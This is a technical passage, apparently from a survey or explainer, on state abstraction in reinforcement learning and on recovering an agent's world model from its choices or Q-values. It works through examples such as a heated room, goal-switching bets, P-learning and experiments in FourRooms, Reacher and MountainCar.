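If the goal gives one point per step forever and γ is 0.9, then Kᵣ is 0, Kₚ is 0.1, and the bound on the loss is 9 points. The maximum possible return is 10, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Ravindran and Barto point out that the actual loss may be zero, because a policy depends only on how the actions rank. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives a bound based on values instead. If merged states have Q-values within ε of each other, the optimal values calculated from the merged states are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), even if the states have quite different dynamics.

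The exact rules also give states the agent never visits as much weight as those it visits constantly. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead weights differences in reward and dynamics by how often a policy visits each state, which permits much smaller models. By that standard, an agent that never steps into the pit has little reason to distinguish the corridors. So high performance alone doesn't show that an agent has kept every distinction the exact rules require.

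### World models that give the right values

The rules above compare states within one world. Value equivalence compares whole world models, including models that are wrong about the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it using a one-step calculation called the Bellman operator. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the operator gives

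T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

the expected reward of acting once as π would, plus the discounted score of the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both for every policy and function in the sets.

Each pair of a policy and a function gives equations that an admissible model must satisfy. Adding policies or functions therefore either shrinks the set of admissible models or leaves it unchanged, and the true model always remains in the set.

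In the room, a model must specify eight probabilities for each action in each state, one for each possible next state. Suppose the rewards are known and the policies together try both actions in every state. Each function v then fixes one weighted sum of the eight probabilities, Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′). Eight functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, give eight independent equations that only the true probabilities solve. But if every policy always heats, no set of functions can constrain the model's predictions for when the heater is off.

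An agent may never need most functions of the state, because they are not the value of any policy. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that a model give the correct value for each policy in a chosen set. Even when the set includes every policy, several models generally meet this requirement, and planning with any of them gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues also use this requirement to interpret the training of MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model.

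They show that if part of the state has no effect on the value of any policy in the set, a model can give that part any dynamics. For example, it could predict that heating a white room for an hour turns the walls blue. As long as the policies ignore colour, the model still gets their values right, but a researcher who extracted it perfectly would learn something false about the walls. If the set also included a policy that heats only white rooms, the model would get that policy's value wrong, because it would predict that the policy stops heating after an hour.

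### Adding goals

An agent with several goals must keep every distinction that any one of them needs because, as in Wentworth's proof, an agent that merges two states can't act differently in them. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) expresses this requirement for a set of reward functions. A representation φ is sufficient for acting optimally if, whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the optimal policy is the same in s₁ and s₂ for every reward function in the set. The paper defines sufficiency for optimal values in the same way.

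Suppose the agent in the room can also receive two other goals. To keep paper dry, it should heat whenever the air is humid. To dry fresh paint, it should heat only if the walls are blue. Each goal alone requires the agent to distinguish two classes of states. Comfort and dry paper together require four classes, and all three goals together require the agent to distinguish all eight states.

The variety of the goals matters more than their number. A hundred goals that all concern temperature would leave wall colour as irrelevant as before. To carry knowledge from old tasks to new ones, Walsh and colleagues propose keeping any feature that mattered in at least one old task. They warn that these features may not be enough if there are few old tasks or the new one is unusual.

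An agent that receives its goal and its observations together can discard wall colour once it registers that the goal is comfort. The requirement to keep all eight states applies to whatever the agent stores before it knows its goal, as in Wentworth's theorem, and to the whole system's behaviour across goals. In a network that combines the goal with the observations halfway through, a researcher should look for wall colour before that point.

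### What it takes to predict an absence

All these rules restrict which states an agent may merge, but they never require it to merge any. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends several of the rules to agents that must remember past observations, and defines each as a condition that merged states have to meet. An agent that keeps all eight states of the room apart satisfies every rule in the table above, so the rules can predict that a feature is present but not that it is absent.

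As in Wentworth's theorem, predicting which distinctions the agent lacks requires a further assumption, here that training pushes the agent to discard what it doesn't need. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) makes this pressure explicit by penalizing each bit the agent retains about states and actions, and weighing the penalty against the error that merging causes. If the eight states of the room are equally likely, identifying the state takes 3 bits, identifying which of the three bisimulation classes it belongs to takes 1.5, and identifying the best action takes 1. An optimal agent with a one-bit memory would have to discard the humidity.

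Training can also push an agent to keep more than its task needs. According to Ni and colleagues, an agent learning accurate optimal values needs to distinguish only states whose optimal values differ. If it must also predict its own next internal state, it has to meet the bisimulation conditions. If it must predict its next observation, it has to keep whatever helps it do so, which may include the colour of the walls. Rakelly and colleagues show that a representation trained to predict its own future as fully as possible is sufficient for any reward function, though it may keep many predictable but useless features.

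Other training objectives discard too much. A network trained to infer which action led from one state to the next can lose anything the agent doesn't control, such as a traffic light, even if reward depends on it. Kim (2026) notes in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a state representation can also predict observations well and still lack distinctions that affect reward. An agent that relied on such a representation could fail at its task, and the claim that a feature must be present holds only for agents that succeed.

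The predictions below are for an agent that acts optimally and whose Q-values, if it has any, are accurate. "No" means that success doesn't require the feature to show up there, though an agent might still reveal it by how it chooses between equally good actions. Entries under "May be absent" are predictions of absence only if we also assume that training removes unneeded information.

| What the feature changes | Must be present | May be absent | Readable from actions | Readable from optimal Q-values | Readable from activations |
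|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best action (temperature) | Always | Never | Yes | Yes | Yes, in principle |
| Only which action name is right (arm of the cross) | Somewhere in the agent | From the reduced model | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside the reduced model |
| Values, but not the best action (humidity in a cold room) | If the agent relies on accurate values | If it only has to choose actions | No | Yes | If the agent kept it |
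| Later dynamics, but not optimal values (which corridor, at the first square) | If the agent must predict its next internal state or evaluate other policies | If it needs only optimal values | No | No | If the agent kept it |
| Nothing that affects reward (wall colour) | If the agent must predict observations that show it | Otherwise | No | No | If the agent kept it |
| The best action under another goal (wall colour, when drying paint) | Until the agent knows its current goal | Once it knows that the goal is a different one | Under that goal | Under that goal | Yes, before the goal enters |

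## Recovering the environment's dynamics from behaviour alone

If an agent has the right kind of goals, a researcher can infer from its choices both which states it distinguishes and the probabilities in the transition function, and so recover a world model without inspecting the agent's internals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that succeed at a broad enough range of goals, and gives an algorithm for recovering the model. The paper presents the result as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise from reacting to the world without an internal model of it.

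### What the agent must be able to do

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other through some sequence of actions. The eight-state room doesn't meet this last condition because its humidity never changes. An agent that starts in dry air never encounters humid air, so we can't use any goal to test what it expects in a humid room. The agent must also observe the full state and choose its actions deterministically.

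The agent receives its goal as an input. A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals combine simple ones, either in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine, through a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or to find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair fails with the chance that it never finds an engineer. The depth n of a composite goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

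Real agents fall short of the best possible performance, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, the policy alone determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

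√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. The bound tightens as the agent masters deeper goals or fails less often, and it holds however the agent learned and whatever its internal design.

### Finding the switching point

Suppose that heating a cold room for an hour makes it warm with probability 0.35, and that the room always cools down again eventually. To recover the 0.35, the researcher gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

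- Start by switching the heater on. Then heat the cold room 20 times, with at most k successes.
- Start by leaving the heater off. Then heat the cold room 20 times, with more than k successes.

The agent uses its first action only to declare which alternative it is pursuing. After that, skill hardly matters. Every state is reachable and there is no deadline, so the agent can always return to a cold room and try to heat it the required 20 times. Its chance of success depends only on how many of the 20 tries succeed, which follows a binomial distribution. The researcher reads the first action, raises k by one and asks again.

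| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better choice | Relative loss from the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | More than k | 68% |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | More than k | 29% |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | At most k | 34% |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | At most k | 69% |

An optimal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and switches to "at most k" at 7. The switch marks the median number of successes, and dividing 7 by the 20 tries gives 0.35. The published algorithm subtracts a half from 7 before dividing, which gives 0.325. The exact match with 0.35 is partly luck, since any probability between about 0.33 and 0.38 would make the agent switch at the same point.

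An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but only where the wrong choice causes a small loss. Every loss in the last column is too large for a deterministic agent with a failure rate of 0.2, so it too must switch at 7. If its failure rate were 0.5, it could choose wrongly at 6 and at 7, and the first switch might come at 6, 7 or 8.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The only input is the agent's choice of first action, so the procedure works even when a company keeps the network's weights private.

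### Depth, tries and rare events

In the 2025 theorem, n is goal depth, but in the main theorem of *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), n is the number of tries. In the 2025 setup, each try contains two sub-goals (heat the cold room, then land in the right state), and the opening action adds one more, so N tries make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Written in terms of tries, the 2025 bound is √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ). For P = 0.35, an optimal agent and 20 tries, which is a depth of 41, the bound is 0.107. Mistaking the 20 for a depth would give 0.155.

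This bound holds for every failure rate below 1, so it overstates the error for good agents. Richens and colleagues show that when δ is small and there are many tries, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√N + 1/N. For an optimal agent and 1,000 tries, the general bound allows an error of 0.015, while the sharper one allows about 0.003.

Information about rare events is lost first. With 20 tries, an optimal agent prefers "no successes at all" whenever the event's probability on each try is below about 3.4 per cent, so it makes the same choices whether the event happens 3 per cent of the time, once in a thousand times or never. The agent doesn't need to represent the difference to succeed at goals of this depth, and a researcher who tests only such goals can't tell whether it does.

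### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

The simplified version compares unbroken runs of successes and failures. To estimate a success probability of 0.35, the researcher first offers a choice between one success and one failure. The agent picks the failure, so the probability of success must be below a half. The researcher then offers 20 failures in a row or k successes in a row. Eight successes are slightly more likely than 20 failures and nine are less likely, so the agent switches to the failures when k reaches nine. Using the midpoint, 8.5, and solving p^8.5 = (1 − p)^20 gives an estimate of 0.356.

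This is more accurate than counting, but it requires the agent to rank two outcomes that it will almost never see. Eight successes in a row happen about once in 4,400 attempts, and 20 failures in a row about once in 5,500. The agents in the experiment could rank them because each had built an explicit model from its data and planned with it. The algorithm was given only their choices, so the experiment tests whether it can recover a model that is known to exist. It isn't evidence that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

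The average error in the recovered probabilities was:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of data | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goal depth from 10 to 50 reduces the error considerably for most of the agents, but increasing it from 50 to 600 barely reduces it for any of them. Deeper goals allow a finer measurement of the agent's model, and past a certain point the remaining error is in the model itself. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations would typically be off by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the last column.

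Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. Its failure rate, as the theorem defines it, was therefore 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The recovered models were still fairly accurate because the agents did well on average. The models' average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4 per cent.

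Nayebi later proved a bound that requires only that the shortfall be low on average over all transitions and all values of k. The bound is loose. With 400 tries and an average shortfall of 4 per cent, one version allows an average error of about 0.15, several times the error found in the experiment. Bounding the average error also does not show which transitions the agent has right.

### Agents that are competent only in places

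Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent meets the original condition. Richens and colleagues had pointed out that even an agent with a failure rate close to 1 must have an accurate model if it stays within that rate on deep enough goals. Lu and colleagues prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal, at least if it is deterministic and acts only on the current state and goal. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that completes one step 99 per cent as often as an optimal agent will complete 100 such steps in a row only 37 per cent as often.

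They therefore certify one transition at a time. Their algorithm offers the agent a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes, and records where the agent switches. It then checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability and a low failure rate. For certified transitions, they prove that the error is at most of order 1/n plus a term proportional to δ.

At n = 100, they report that their bound allows an error of 0.67 per cent, against 5.31 per cent for the 2025 bound. Part of this gap arises because n is the number of tries in their algorithm, but they enter it into the older formula as a depth. With 100 tries in both, the older bound would allow about 3.7 per cent.

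The larger limitation is that certification requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. A researcher who has that already knows how the world works, so the method is useful for auditing the agent but not for learning about the world from it. In a maze of 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where the agent's transitions had passed certification, and a pen and paper where they hadn't. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when sent to write on the paper.

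They also show why some outside check is necessary. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false world in which the same behaviour counts as competent. A researcher who sees only the behaviour and assumes the agent is competent could recover that false world.

### One step is not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that recovery fails completely for myopic agents, whose goals depend only on the state right after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every possible set of target states, its policy does not narrow down any individual transition probability.

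The proof uses an environment in which the probability of each next state does not depend on the action. Every policy is then optimal for one-step goals, whatever those probabilities are, so observing an agent's policy cannot rule out any transition probability between 0 and 1.

In the cold room, an optimal myopic agent that wants warmth will switch the heater on. This shows that heating works at least as well as doing nothing, but the chances of warmth could be 0.9 with the heater and 0.1 without it, or 0.02 and 0.01. With one-step goals, a researcher can only compare actions with each other. Goals that count successes let the researcher compare one action with an adjustable scale, as bets at varying odds do.

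### Randomised agents and simpler goals

If an agent randomises between the two choices, its shortfall on each question is the probability that it makes the worse one multiplied by the relative loss from doing so. At k = 6 the loss is 29 per cent, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 may choose wrongly up to 70 per cent of the time. At k = 7 the limit is about 60 per cent. At k = 5 and k = 8 the losses are large enough that the agent must choose correctly more than half the time.

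Cifuentes extends the theorem to such agents by looking for the last k at which the agent chooses "more than k" at least as often as "at most k". He works through this same case, with a probability of 0.35, 20 tries and δ = 0.2. The last such k could be 5, 6 or 7, giving an estimate of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. His general bound for this case is 0.23, about twice the 0.12 that the original theorem gives for a deterministic agent.

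The failure rate must also be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives succeeds half the time, regardless of the probability or k. The best possible agent succeeds at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate never exceeds 0.5, and its choices reveal nothing about the environment. Below that threshold, an agent that randomises must still reflect the environment. Randomising makes the estimate less precise, but the error still shrinks to zero as the number of tries grows.

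Cifuentes also narrows the set of goals the agent has to be good at. The formal version of a goal such as "at most 7 successes in 20 tries" lists every acceptable order of successes and failures, and 20 tries can turn out in more than a million ways. He proves that goals with two alternatives are enough, where each alternative is an unbroken run like those in the 2025 experiment. When the probability is 0.35, the agent prefers two failures in a row to one success, which puts the probability below 0.382, and prefers one success to three failures in a row, which puts it above 0.317. For a deterministic agent with a fixed failure rate below one half, the error falls as log N/N, faster than the 1/√N of the general 2025 bound.

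### Worlds the agent cannot fully see

The original theorem requires an agent that observes the true state. Cifuentes removes this requirement too, but the result seems to prove too much, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent.

The explanation is that the goals concern the true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually heat the cold room 20 times without knowing that it has done so, and no better strategy exists. The only action that takes skill is the first, which declares a bet on how often the heating will work. An optimal agent needs the right odds for that bet, but it doesn't need to recognise a cold room. Cifuentes notes that an agent can therefore achieve a goal without realising it, and that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

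The conclusion changes if the goals concern observations. If every state produces the same observation, all policies do equally well at every such goal, so an optimal agent needs to know nothing about the transition probabilities. How much can be recovered in less extreme cases is an open problem. Nayebi is more cautious about partial observation in general. He concludes that good performance doesn't reveal the hidden dynamics without further assumptions, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. Cifuentes's theorem is relevant when an agent is scored on the true state, as it can be in a simulator. An agent that learns from its own sensors usually has goals that can be checked with those sensors, and a researcher may be able to recover only what the sensors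 can distinguish.

### An agent with a single reward

Most reinforcement learning agents pursue one reward and never face thousands of either-or questions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment if the policy is optimal. If the environment has n states and m actions, and an observer initially considers all possible transition functions equally likely, learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that is a non-constant function of the state, whether the agent maximises discounted reward, average reward or, with minor conditions, the total over a fixed number of steps.

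The proof divides the space of possible environments into regions according to which policy is optimal. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies. For any two of them, swapping the effects of their actions wherever they differ turns every environment where the first is optimal into one where the second is. The swap preserves volume, so all the regions are equally large. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which provides n log m bits of information, or log m bits per state.

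With 20 states and 5 actions, a policy provides at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, since the 20 probabilities for each state and action must add up to one. That is about one bit for every 41 parameters, and each parameter is a real number that no finite number of bits can specify exactly. Whatever an observer initially believes, learning which of the mⁿ possible policies an agent follows, for n states and m actions, provides at most n log m bits on average. The many-goal agent has no such limit, because each new question can add information. With 20 tries per question, a search that halves the range of k each time needs about five questions for each of the 2,000 transitions, or 10,000 answers in total.

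The result does not cover exactly symmetric environments, because they have ties. If two actions in some state have identical effects, or two routes are equally good, then several policies are optimal, and the agent's choice among them gives no information about the world. The golf course on which a putter works at any angle is an extreme case. Harwood and colleagues can ignore such environments because ties require exact equality between real numbers. Environments with ties have zero volume in the space of all transition functions, just as a line has zero area within a square, so an environment drawn at random has zero probability of having a tie.

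Researchers seldom train agents in randomly drawn environments, though. The mazes, grids and board games they use are full of symmetries and of moves that always work, so the figure of n log m bits fits them less well than it fits a typical random environment. The figure also applies only to exactly optimal policies, and Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal ones to future work.

The result holds even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided that it might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about myopic agents. Seeing the agent switch the heater on rules out every world in which heating works less well than doing nothing, but it doesn't rule out any particular value for the chance that heating works. The 46 bits consist of comparisons, which a researcher can't turn into a table of probabilities.

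An agent's actions show which option it ranks first, but not by how much. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* starts instead from the agent's Q-values, which contain more information, and recovers the environment's dynamics from far fewer goals.

### What even an ideal agent leaves open

Even if an agent were optimal for goals of every depth, so that a researcher could recover the whole transition function exactly, some facts about the world would still be missing.

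One is the direction of causation between simultaneous events. Suppose an hour of heating sometimes leaves the air humid and the window misted over, and the two always occur together. The transition function gives the probability of this joint result, but not whether the humid air mists the window or the wet window makes the air humid. Richens and colleagues note that almost any transition function is compatible with either direction, and that an agent can plan optimally for every goal without knowing which is right.

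The direction of causation matters once the world changes. If somebody fits a window that never mists, the air will stay just as humid if humidity causes the mist, but become drier if the mist causes the humidity. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Together, the two results imply that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a fixed one.

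Nayebi adds that the transition function doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a heater has two settings, each of which warms the room half the time. The agent tries the first and the room stays cold. If both settings depend on the same faulty fuse, the second would have failed too. If each has its own fuse and the two fail independently, the second would have had a one-half chance of working. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. The transition function determines the answer only when the environment is deterministic.

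### The true dynamics and the agent's beliefs

The 2025 theorem concerns the real transition probabilities, which may differ from what the agent believes, and it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. Suppose that an agent wrongly believes heating works with probability 0.6, and plans perfectly on that basis. It will switch at k = 12, and the algorithm will return about 0.6, which matches the agent's belief but is a poor estimate of the real probability. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent violates its assumption. At k = 11 the agent bets on "more than 11 successes", which has a 2 per cent chance, when the alternative has a 98 per cent chance.

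The algorithm can also make the opposite error and underestimate what an agent knows. An agent might know that the probability is 0.35 and still choose badly, perhaps because training left it with a habit of switching the heater on first. The algorithm would then return a value near zero. Richens and colleagues accept that this can happen when an agent plans poorly, and that probes of its activations might succeed in such cases, although they suspect that tests which intervene on those activations are circular.

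They also show that if the agent is nearly optimal with respect to its own model, instead of the real world, the same algorithm recovers that model with the same error bound. A researcher can't tell from the switching point alone which assumption holds. To check the original assumption on these goals, the researcher has to know the best achievable chance of success, and calculating that requires the probability that the algorithm is meant to find. In practice, the researcher would have to measure the agent's competence on other tasks, or on a sample of transitions with known probabilities, and assume that it extends to the rest.

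Even when the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that the policy as a whole determines the dynamics. A lookup table could meet the theorem's conditions, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses its world model for planning.

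## Recovering the dynamics from an agent's value estimates

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* proves that an agent's Q-values can determine the transition function with far fewer goals than Richens and colleagues' method needs, and introduces P-learning, a method for extracting it.

P-learning reverses Q-learning, which adjusts Q-values until they fit an agent's experience of a fixed world. In P-learning, a researcher holds the trained agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition function until it fits them. The researcher queries only the agent and the candidate, not the environment.

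### One equation for each goal

Suppose the reward depends on the goal g and on the state s′ that the agent reaches. The Bellman equation then says that

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′|s, a) M(s′, g), where M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g).

V(s′, g) is the average of the agent's Q-values in s′, weighted by how often its policy takes each action there. M(s′, g) is therefore what arriving in s′ is worth to an agent with goal g. A researcher who knows the Q-values, the policy, the rewards and the discount factor can calculate every term except the transition probabilities.

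Each goal supplies one equation for each pair of state and action. The equations for one pair form a linear system, MP = Q. The matrix M has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state, P lists the unknown probabilities, and Q lists the Q-values. In the behavioural experiment's environment, which has 20 states and 5 actions, 20 suitable goals would give 2,000 Q-values for 2,000 unknown probabilities.

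### What the values leave undetermined

Suppose an action leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the agent's goal is the first state. Reaching the goal is worth 1, and reaching either of the other states is worth 0.9, because the agent still has to get from there to the goal. The Q-value of the action is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.92.

A researcher who knows only the M-values (1, 0.9, 0.9) and the Q-value (0.92) can recover only p₁. The probabilities sum to one, so the equation simplifies to 0.92 = 0.9 + 0.1p₁, which gives p₁ = 0.2. The other two probabilities must add up to 0.8, but any split between them gives the same Q-value.

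A second goal, with M-values (0.9, 1, 0.8), separates them. Its Q-value is also 0.92, and the equation simplifies to 0.92 = 0.8 + 0.1p₁ + 0.2p₂. Since p₁ is 0.2, p₂ must be 0.5, which leaves 0.3 for p₃.

P-learning reaches such solutions gradually. In its simplest form, the researcher starts with a guess P₀ and repeatedly replaces P with P − αMᵀ(MP − Q), where α is a small step size. The term MP − Q is the current error for each goal, and Mᵀ turns these errors into corrections to the probabilities. If α is small enough, the process converges to

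P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀.

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which equals the ordinary inverse if M has one. The first term is the part of the answer that the Q-values determine. The second is the part they do not determine, which keeps its value from the researcher's starting guess.

The first goal alone shows why. With an extra row of ones in M to make the probabilities sum to one, the second and third columns of M are identical, so every correction changes p₂ and p₃ by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its starting value.

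| Starting guess | Result with the first goal | Result with both goals |
|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.05, 0.75) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.2, −0.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |

The last guess produces a negative probability. The researcher can prevent this by forcing the candidate back to valid probabilities after each step, but the split between p₂ and p₃ would still depend on the guess. The researcher can find out with little effort which parts of an extracted model come from the agent by running P-learning from several different guesses.

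Even with both goals, small errors in the Q-values can cause larger errors in the recovered probabilities. If the agent's first Q-value were 0.93 instead of 0.92, the recovered probabilities would be (0.3, 0.45, 0.25). The error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.1 in p₁ because the M-values for the first goal differ by only 0.1. In general, the inversion magnifies errors more when the M-values of different states are more alike.

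### How many goals are enough

In a deterministic world, an action leads to a single state, so its Q-value must equal that state's M-value. The researcher only has to find the state with that M-value. One goal is enough if no two states have the same M-value, which is true for almost every possible reward function.

The rewards that researchers usually choose are among the exceptions. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a state's value depends only on its distance from the goal, so equally distant states have equal values. An earlier draft of *Inverting the Bellman Equation* notes that one can then recover only a coarse model that merges these states. Adding random noise to the rewards makes their values differ, but the noise must be present while the agent is learning.

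Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already rearranged the Bellman equation to infer dynamics from a single value function, and discussed when the next state can be identified. His result covers deterministic worlds and assumes that states far apart have clearly different values. According to *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, this assumption rarely holds in practice.

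Matching recovers a deterministic world exactly even from slightly wrong Q-values, provided the error is less than Δ/(2(1 + γm)), where Δ is the smallest gap between the M-values of two states, summed over goals, γ is the discount factor, and m is the number of actions. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the error must be below about a tenth of the smallest gap. Once the error reaches half the gap, no method can guarantee exact recovery.

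Recovering the dynamics of a stochastic world generally requires at least as many goals as states. The goals must also differ enough that M is invertible or, if there are more goals than states, has independent columns. A separate goal for reaching each state almost always works. The paper constructs a three-state world where this fails, but only when the discount factor is exactly 1/√2.

Fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. If the researcher knows which N states an action can lead to, N − 1 goals with generic rewards determine their probabilities, as two goals did for the three states above. If the researcher knows only N, 2N − 1 goals are enough. For worlds with continuous states, the paper's results cover deterministic dynamics, but they cover stochastic dynamics only for agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal.

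The theorem about behaviour assumed that the agent was good at achieving its goals. These results assume only that the agent's Q-values are accurate for the policy it follows, even if that policy is bad.

Some agents estimate values for several policies or discount factors, but in general these can't replace estimates for extra goals. Suppose an action leads to one of three states that the agent can never leave, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. Probabilities of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an average reward of 1 per step. Changing the policy doesn't help distinguish them, because the agent's later actions have no effect, and changing the discount factor rescales the values of all three states equally. A second goal that rewarded only the middle state would distinguish them.

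### A unique answer may still be wrong

If there are as many goals as states, almost any set of numbers in place of the Q-values gives exactly one solution to MP = Q. An untrained agent's arbitrary Q-values would therefore produce a unique "world model", probably with some negative probabilities, so successful extraction isn't evidence that the agent has learned anything about the world. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* presents the ability to extract a model from arbitrary values as a way to study agents whose values have not converged, and accepts that the model may not resemble the real world.

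A stricter test is possible when there are more goals than states, because the equations then outnumber the unknowns and there may be no transition function that satisfies all of them. If one transition function nearly satisfies them all, the agent's values for different goals are consistent with a single model of the world, much as the choices about the painting and the carpet had to be consistent with one probability of humid air. Most of the experiments below use far fewer goals than states, so they rely on other checks.

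### Four rooms, an arm and a car

The simplest experiments use FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms, where an agent can move in four directions. The researchers trained agents with PQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and extracted a model from each. They then used the extracted models to plan routes to two goals that the agents had never trained on. Both goals included cells to avoid.

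| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | No error in the model; optimal routes |
| Windy: the agent veers 90° left or right half the time | 4 | Return within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting: four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Return within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results match the theory, partly because of how the experiments were designed. In the deterministic version, the researchers subtracted a random number between 0 and 1 from the reward for each cell. This noise was as large as the reward for reaching the goal, and it gave every cell a distinctive value. In the windy version, they restricted the model's predictions to the current cell and its four neighbours. This left five unknown probabilities for each action, which four goals are enough to determine.

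The paper calls the third result surprising because the general theorem requires 68 goals. But that number is for worlds where any action could lead anywhere. In this grid, only the teleporting cells are random, and each can lead to only 16 cells. By the paper's result for worlds where actions have few possible outcomes, 31 generic goals would be enough, and every other move would need only one. One of the two test goals also ruled out entering the teleporting cells, so planning for it didn't require knowing where they lead.

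Extraction can also produce a model that leads to bad plans. *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, an earlier poster on the same approach, reports results from a four-room grid with 68 states. The extracted model was perfect with 40 goals. With 35 goals, plans made inside the model were suboptimal, and with 30 they were dangerous.

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state consists of the two joint angles, the speeds at which they change, and the position of the fingertip. The agents trained on four goals, each rewarding them for bringing the fingertip close to a particular point. The theory's guarantee for this kind of reward requires goals that cover the whole state space, and four goals are far too few.

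The extracted model was nevertheless very accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.00012. The researchers used it to plan for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any in training, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. The policies were close to optimal on all three, including the last, although no training goal had rewarded joint speed.

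The agent's Q-values, with a normalised error of 0.57, were much less accurate than the model recovered from them. The model can be more accurate because P-learning depends more on how values change from one state to the next than on their overall level. Away from the goal, where the reward is zero, doubling every Q-value would not change which next state satisfies the equation Q = γV(s′). Q-learning also trains the network to satisfy this equation for the transitions the agent experiences, so the true next state may fit well long before the values are accurate.

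In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The model recovered from an agent trained on four target positions had a normalised error of 0.0067. Planning with this model worked for new goals, such as reaching a given speed, or reaching the hilltop without exceeding a speed limit that the fastest route would break. A second agent, trained on four target speeds and no positions, yielded almost the same model. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

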